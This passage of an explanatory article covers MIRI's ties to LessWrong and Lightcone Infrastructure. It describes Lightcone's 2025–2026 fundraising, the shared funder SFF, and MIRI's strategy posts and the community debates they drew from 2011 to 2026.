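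Habryka's control also depends on his finding donors. On 13 December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure appealed for money, with less than a month's funds left. It needed about $2 million to carry on as before in 2026 and hoped to raise $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million and could not get firm promises of more, Habryka expected to close the organisation and begin selling Lighthaven. He promised to find somewhere suitable for LessWrong's content, but did not want to run the site on a much smaller budget. He didn't mention MIRI, whose licence and domain name would be very important if Lightcone closed.

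Most of the risk came from projects other than the forum. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million. Lightcone's other work, including LessWrong, used about $1.7 million in donations. The team also had to pay $1 million of interest postponed from the year before. Altogether, Lightcone spent about $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations almost exactly covered the difference.

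SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations up to $2.6 million, or at most $325,000. The rate was originally 25%, but it was cut because of a settlement Lightcone reached with FTX's bankruptcy estate after the exchange collapsed. Tallinn and a company that works mainly for him provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, and Tallinn treated part of this as an advance on later gifts. He will therefore give Lightcone only half of what SFF's evaluators recommend until he has held back $1.29 million. Longterm Wiki, a database that AI models help to check, lists a 2025 SFF award to Lightcone of $661,000 plus a matching pledge of $650,000. The pledge is 25% of $2.6 million, which is consistent with Habryka's account of the original rate.

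By June 2026 donors had given $1,457,155 through the page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, just above the level at which Habryka expected to close and well short of $2 million. SFF's match would add about $182,000 if it applied to the whole sum and was not already included in it. Lightcone also accepted gifts in other ways, such as direct cryptocurrency transfers, so the true total may be higher.

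One donor explained in *My 2025 donations so far* that they gave $100,000 mainly out of respect for Habryka's thinking and judgement. The donor decided not to repeat the gift, and suggested that one or two people keep LessWrong going while the rest of the team did something new. Mikhail Samin, who advised against donating, argued that LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends. If he is right, MIRI or anybody else could run the forum fairly cheaply, though probably without the developers who revived it.

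### A shared funder

MIRI also takes money from SFF. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its first fundraiser in six years raised $1.8 million from individual donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. Early in 2026, MIRI received another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. SFF supplied about a tenth of the $16.3 million total.

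MIRI and Lightcone are also both involved in the grant process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of MIRI, among SFF's twelve evaluators in 2025. Lightcone helped build the software that SFF uses to divide up the money. Habryka also cites Soares among the people who have donated to Lightcone or strongly recommended it.

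These ties do not necessarily let MIRI's staff steer grants to Lightcone, because SFF is strict about conflicts of interest. Habryka estimates that about half of SFF's evaluators have had to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone because they are friends with its team, which he thinks has cost Lightcone money. Soares and Bourgon may well have been among those who recused themselves in 2025.

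Tallinn has more influence over Lightcone than over MIRI because Lightcone has few other large funders. Habryka believes that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has Lightcone on some kind of blacklist. One of its staff, Eli Rose, gave a milder explanation, saying that Good Ventures, the foundation that finances most of its grants, had withdrawn from the whole area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It stays out of Lightcone's field, though Moskovitz has given MIRI $10 million. MIRI could now carry on for years without SFF's support, but Lightcone probably could not, since it began its last appeal with less than a month's money.

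## What MIRI publishes on LessWrong

MIRI no longer runs LessWrong, but it has continued to announce its plans there. A staff member usually posts the announcement under their own name, with a copy on MIRI's website and sometimes another on the EA Forum. Users then vote on it and argue with it in the comments.

Staff also post their own views, so readers can't always tell whether a post gives MIRI's position. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, says on his profile that his posts give his own views unless he says otherwise. He adds that he and his employer "agree about an awful lot".

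### The new director's answers in 2011

When Muehlhauser took over the Singularity Institute in November 2011 and asked LessWrong users for questions, he could draw on the Institute's first strategic plan. He had spent more than a hundred hours as an intern writing it with everyone in the organisation, and the board had ratified it.

The user JoshuaZ asked whether the Institute should work only on AI or also on rationality. Muehlhauser answered that the Institute planned to move most of its rationality work to a separate organisation, which became CFAR, so that people could support one without the other. He thought the rationality work had been worthwhile. He guessed that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel had brought in a fifth to a quarter of the $250,000 raised in the summer 2011 drive, or $50,000 to $62,500.

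The hardest question came from a user called quartz, who asked what Muehlhauser would do about the Institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". Muehlhauser first took this as a complaint that the Institute published little in academic journals. He had made the same complaint on LessWrong in March 2011, then changed his mind within weeks of moving to the Bay Area. He now argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts than read the journals, and that journal articles took dozens of hours of polishing, appeared four months to two years late, and had to get past reviewers who disliked strange ideas. He offered LessWrong as a working alternative, where Yudkowsky had posted some open problems in decision theory and users had proposed solutions and improved on them.

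Quartz instead wanted a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within 15 years, comparable to the standard works in related fields. Muehlhauser agreed that this would take much more research. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting for somebody to write them up, but he didn't say who would check them, though he had just listed reviewers among the obstacles.

### What the AI Alignment Forum changed

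Seven years later, LessWrong's new team built a separate site for research on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018), a guest post on MIRI's blog, introduced the site on 29 October 2018. By Habryka's account, the field had depended on private conversations with a few people around MIRI and Paul Christiano, a researcher whose approach differed from MIRI's. People who didn't know them had little chance of learning what they currently thought.

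The new site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry in the EA Forum's encyclopedia. "Agent foundations" is MIRI's name for its mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would work, so the older forum was built around MIRI's approach. The new one opened with introductory series from several schools of thought. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, wrote about how an AI could learn human values. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) presented the Garrabrant and Demski series as an introduction to its research.

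Everything on the AI Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where people who aren't members of the forum can comment. The public could therefore read MIRI's technical work alongside its rivals' work, on a site that other people ran. But MIRI published less there than it might have, because it feared speeding up dangerous AI and had adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default. Outsiders still needed a personal contact to learn about much of it.

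### Two posts by Yudkowsky in 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He thought humanity would very probably not survive smarter-than-human AI. He recommended working to make survival slightly more likely without relying on the hope of success, and treating each improvement as a more dignified way to die. Because of the title and the date, readers could not tell whether he was serious or whether MIRI had adopted the idea as policy.

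A MIRI employee tried to settle this in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The employee wrote that the post described Yudkowsky's real views, but that the title was a joke, and so was a passage near the end where he half pretended the whole post was an April Fools' joke. According to the comment, MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its researchers to think in these terms. The largest part of its research leadership, weighted by influence, did consider humanity's chances very low, but other researchers were less gloomy. In a survey the employee had run a year earlier, five people at MIRI put the risk to humanity at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, though five answers may not represent the whole staff.

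So despite its title, the post expressed Yudkowsky's views rather than MIRI's. "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published that June, also gave his own views, listing his reasons for expecting such an AI to kill everyone. MIRI has since come closer to adopting that list as its own. The version of its end-of-2024 update on MIRI's website links to "AGI Ruin" as a longer explanation of the danger.

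One reader had a more serious complaint than the confusing title. Yudkowsky seemed to think that nearly everyone else's approach to alignment would fail too, but he hadn't told those researchers what to do instead, and some of them felt abandoned. The employee suggested trying new approaches, finding ways to understand what happens inside AI models, and building skilled teams that could exploit an unexpected breakthrough. The advice was usable, but only people who read far down a comment thread would have found it. The employee admitted that MIRI owed its readers a proper strategy post and hoped to publish one soon, but it didn't appear until January 2024.

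### Policy before research in 2024

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that post, the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. It appeared on LessWrong on 5 January 2024 and on the EA Forum soon after, earning 216 and 154 points respectively, according to a list of links under an earlier MIRI announcement. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the subject far better.

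Bourgon described MIRI's main work from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities, including the rationality community. MIRI created LessWrong during this period. By his account, it concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the newer research had "largely failed".

MIRI had since grown even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon had also attended a forum in the US Senate that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. But Bourgon wrote that "policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," adding that every other plan looked worse.

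He included a colleague's disagreement in a footnote. Lisa Thiergart thought MIRI was still best at research and should produce technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from legislation in the next one to three years.

The most prominent objection on LessWrong came from the user aysja, who thought people might solve alignment within ten years. Aysja estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence of how hard the problem was. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, because they had the wrong concepts of space and time, and Einstein made rapid progress with better ones. Aysja worried that MIRI had mistaken the limits of its own concepts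 for the limits of the field. The person who replied directly below was sympathetic to most of this and did not try to rebut it.

The objection is strong against MIRI's confidence but weaker against its new priorities. Breakthroughs of this kind are hard to schedule, and someone who thinks one may come within ten years could still want governments to give researchers that time. In a poll reported in a footnote to the update, most MIRI researchers expected roughly human-level AI in under ten years.

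Wei Dai asked how MIRI expected to persuade anyone that alignment was as hard as it claimed. Yudkowsky had said that present-day institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research. If he was right, Dai argued, policymakers would also be unable to tell whether alignment was that hard. Dai added that if the next few years brought real or apparent progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen when it warned about other dangers of AI.

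Someone replying on MIRI's behalf accepted the risk to its credibility, saying MIRI should state what it believed and face the consequences of its mistakes. The respondent argued that policymakers could check that nobody had solved alignment and that experts disagreed about how to, which was easier than judging exactly how hard it was. The respondent also opposed talking more about people misusing AI, because a government that feared its enemies would control a superintelligence might try to build one first.

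This is a good answer about what policymakers can check. It responds less well to Wei Dai's later point in the thread that a mistake by MIRI could discredit everyone else who wanted a pause, including Wei Dai, who put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%. Wei Dai also recalled telling MIRI in 2011 that it was overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment, and thought it was now probably overconfident about how hard alignment was.

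Other readers questioned MIRI's choice of forum. One asked on the EA Forum why MIRI published its main views on LessWrong instead of in journals or the press if it wanted to convince decision-makers. Respondents argued, much as Muehlhauser had in 2011, that journals are slow and that arguments from LessWrong reach officials by word of mouth surprisingly often. A critic replied that few of the people who judge forum posts are experts, and that MIRI had held its views for decades and so had had plenty of time for peer review. That criticism is hard to answer for MIRI's basic argument, but comments on events such as a recent Senate meeting can't wait two years for publication.

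MIRI then published its communications strategy on 29 May 2024, and the post scored even higher, at 325 points. The strategy's stated aim was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. One commenter praised the post's honesty but objected that Yudkowsky had a poor record of predicting AI progress. Yudkowsky defends his record by arguing that outcomes are easier to predict than the steps leading to them, which the commenter called a cop-out. Another user thought this was quite normal, since people can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. The comparison only supports MIRI if its theory of AI is as well tested as climate science, and nobody has been able to test it that way.

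### The 2025 fundraiser

In December 2025 MIRI posted its fundraising appeal on its own website, LessWrong and the EA Forum. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. Since MIRI wanted two years' spending in reserve, it set a target of $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and $1.6 million from SFF matching funds.

LessWrong users noticed that the money was coming in slowly. Mueller pointed out in *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* that the total stood at $547,024, only half of it from donors. Someone else calculated that at this rate donors would give $368,000 by the deadline, and MIRI would lose more than $1.2 million of the match. Both were puzzled that MIRI wasn't promoting the appeal harder. A part-time SFF worker explained that any unclaimed matching money would go back to Tallinn.

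Donations sped up at the end, and MIRI received $1,287,584 from 25 December onwards, including $582,427 on the last day. That was enough to claim the whole match, and the appeal reached 56.7% of its target. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38% of the money. MIRI doesn't report where they had heard of the appeal, so LessWrong's share is unknown.

A reader on the EA Forum asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that some donors want to fund a specific result, while others are willing to pay for a series of unusual experiments, most of which will fail. Sabien said MIRI was mainly addressing the second kind, and that the first should give it less money. The reader replied that other charities with changing projects still explain which ones worked. Sabien then gave a personal opinion that the agent foundations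 research and MIRI's 2025 book were clear successes, and that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

That is unusually candid for a fundraising thread, but donors still have to rely on MIRI's own judgement of what succeeded, much as they did in 2012, when Karnofsky complained about it. LessWrong users had been asking for a fuller account. Under a 2024 newsletter on the site, one asked for a post-mortem on MIRI's agent foundations work, and another for one on its decision to turn to technical research in 2013.

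### The book and MIRI's other channels

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2025. Lightcone worked on its website and marketing, and Habryka claims about 7% of the credit. That must be a personal estimate, but it is a modest one from someone who has to raise money on Lightcone's record. The team behind LessWrong, which MIRI had supported in the past, was now helping MIRI reach people who had never heard of the site.

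Even so, some objections to the book were about old LessWrong posts. Yarrow, an EA Forum reader, cited a review in *Asterisk* magazine by Clara Collier, who observed that around 2008 Yudkowsky had pictured AI as hand-written code and had seen little promise in neural networks, which learn from data. Neural networks then succeeded, yet he reached the same conclusions about them. Sabien answered that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. A chess player facing a much stronger program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win. Yarrow found this unconvincing, because for Yarrow the whole question was whether neural networks think enough like people to be safe. The chess example supports the claim that a superior AI would win a conflict, but not that a conflict would happen.

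MIRI has meanwhile built up its own means of reaching the public. MIRI (2026) reported in March that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service with a podcast, on 30 June. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, and MIRI hopes that people who come for the other news will be more open to its long-term worries. In 2009, Yudkowsky had a similar theory about essays on rationality, though StopWatch takes much less effort to follow than the Sequences did.

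It is unclear how many of its 2026 announcements MIRI has also posted on LessWrong. The StopWatch announcement lists an article in *The Hill*, television appearances, translations of the book and a protest march, but no discussion on LessWrong. In October 2018, MIRI's newsletter still told readers when an article was also available there. MIRI has become more careful about who speaks for it. In autumn 2026, Aaron Scher wrote a statement on the threat from superintelligence that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed "on behalf of MIRI". Such a label would have reduced confusion among readers in April 2022.

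LessWrong users also discuss MIRI campaigns that start elsewhere. In November 2026 MIRI and an agency called Don't Panic launched donotaccept.ai, with a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the video would persuade anyone new to the subject. rcc wrote that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would cause extinction, and that it leaves viewers feeling that human extinction would be bad, which they already thought.

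Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already knew the idea of AI killing off humanity from films such as *The Terminator*, and that many respond better when emotion comes before argument. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people care. Rcc agreed that emotion was a good place to start, but thought most people judge AI by bad customer-service chatbots and would find the link to *The Terminator* far-fetched.

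LessWrong lets readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. After 14 hours, rcc's criticism had 34 points for quality and minus 14 for agreement, and nobody had replied on MIRI's behalf.
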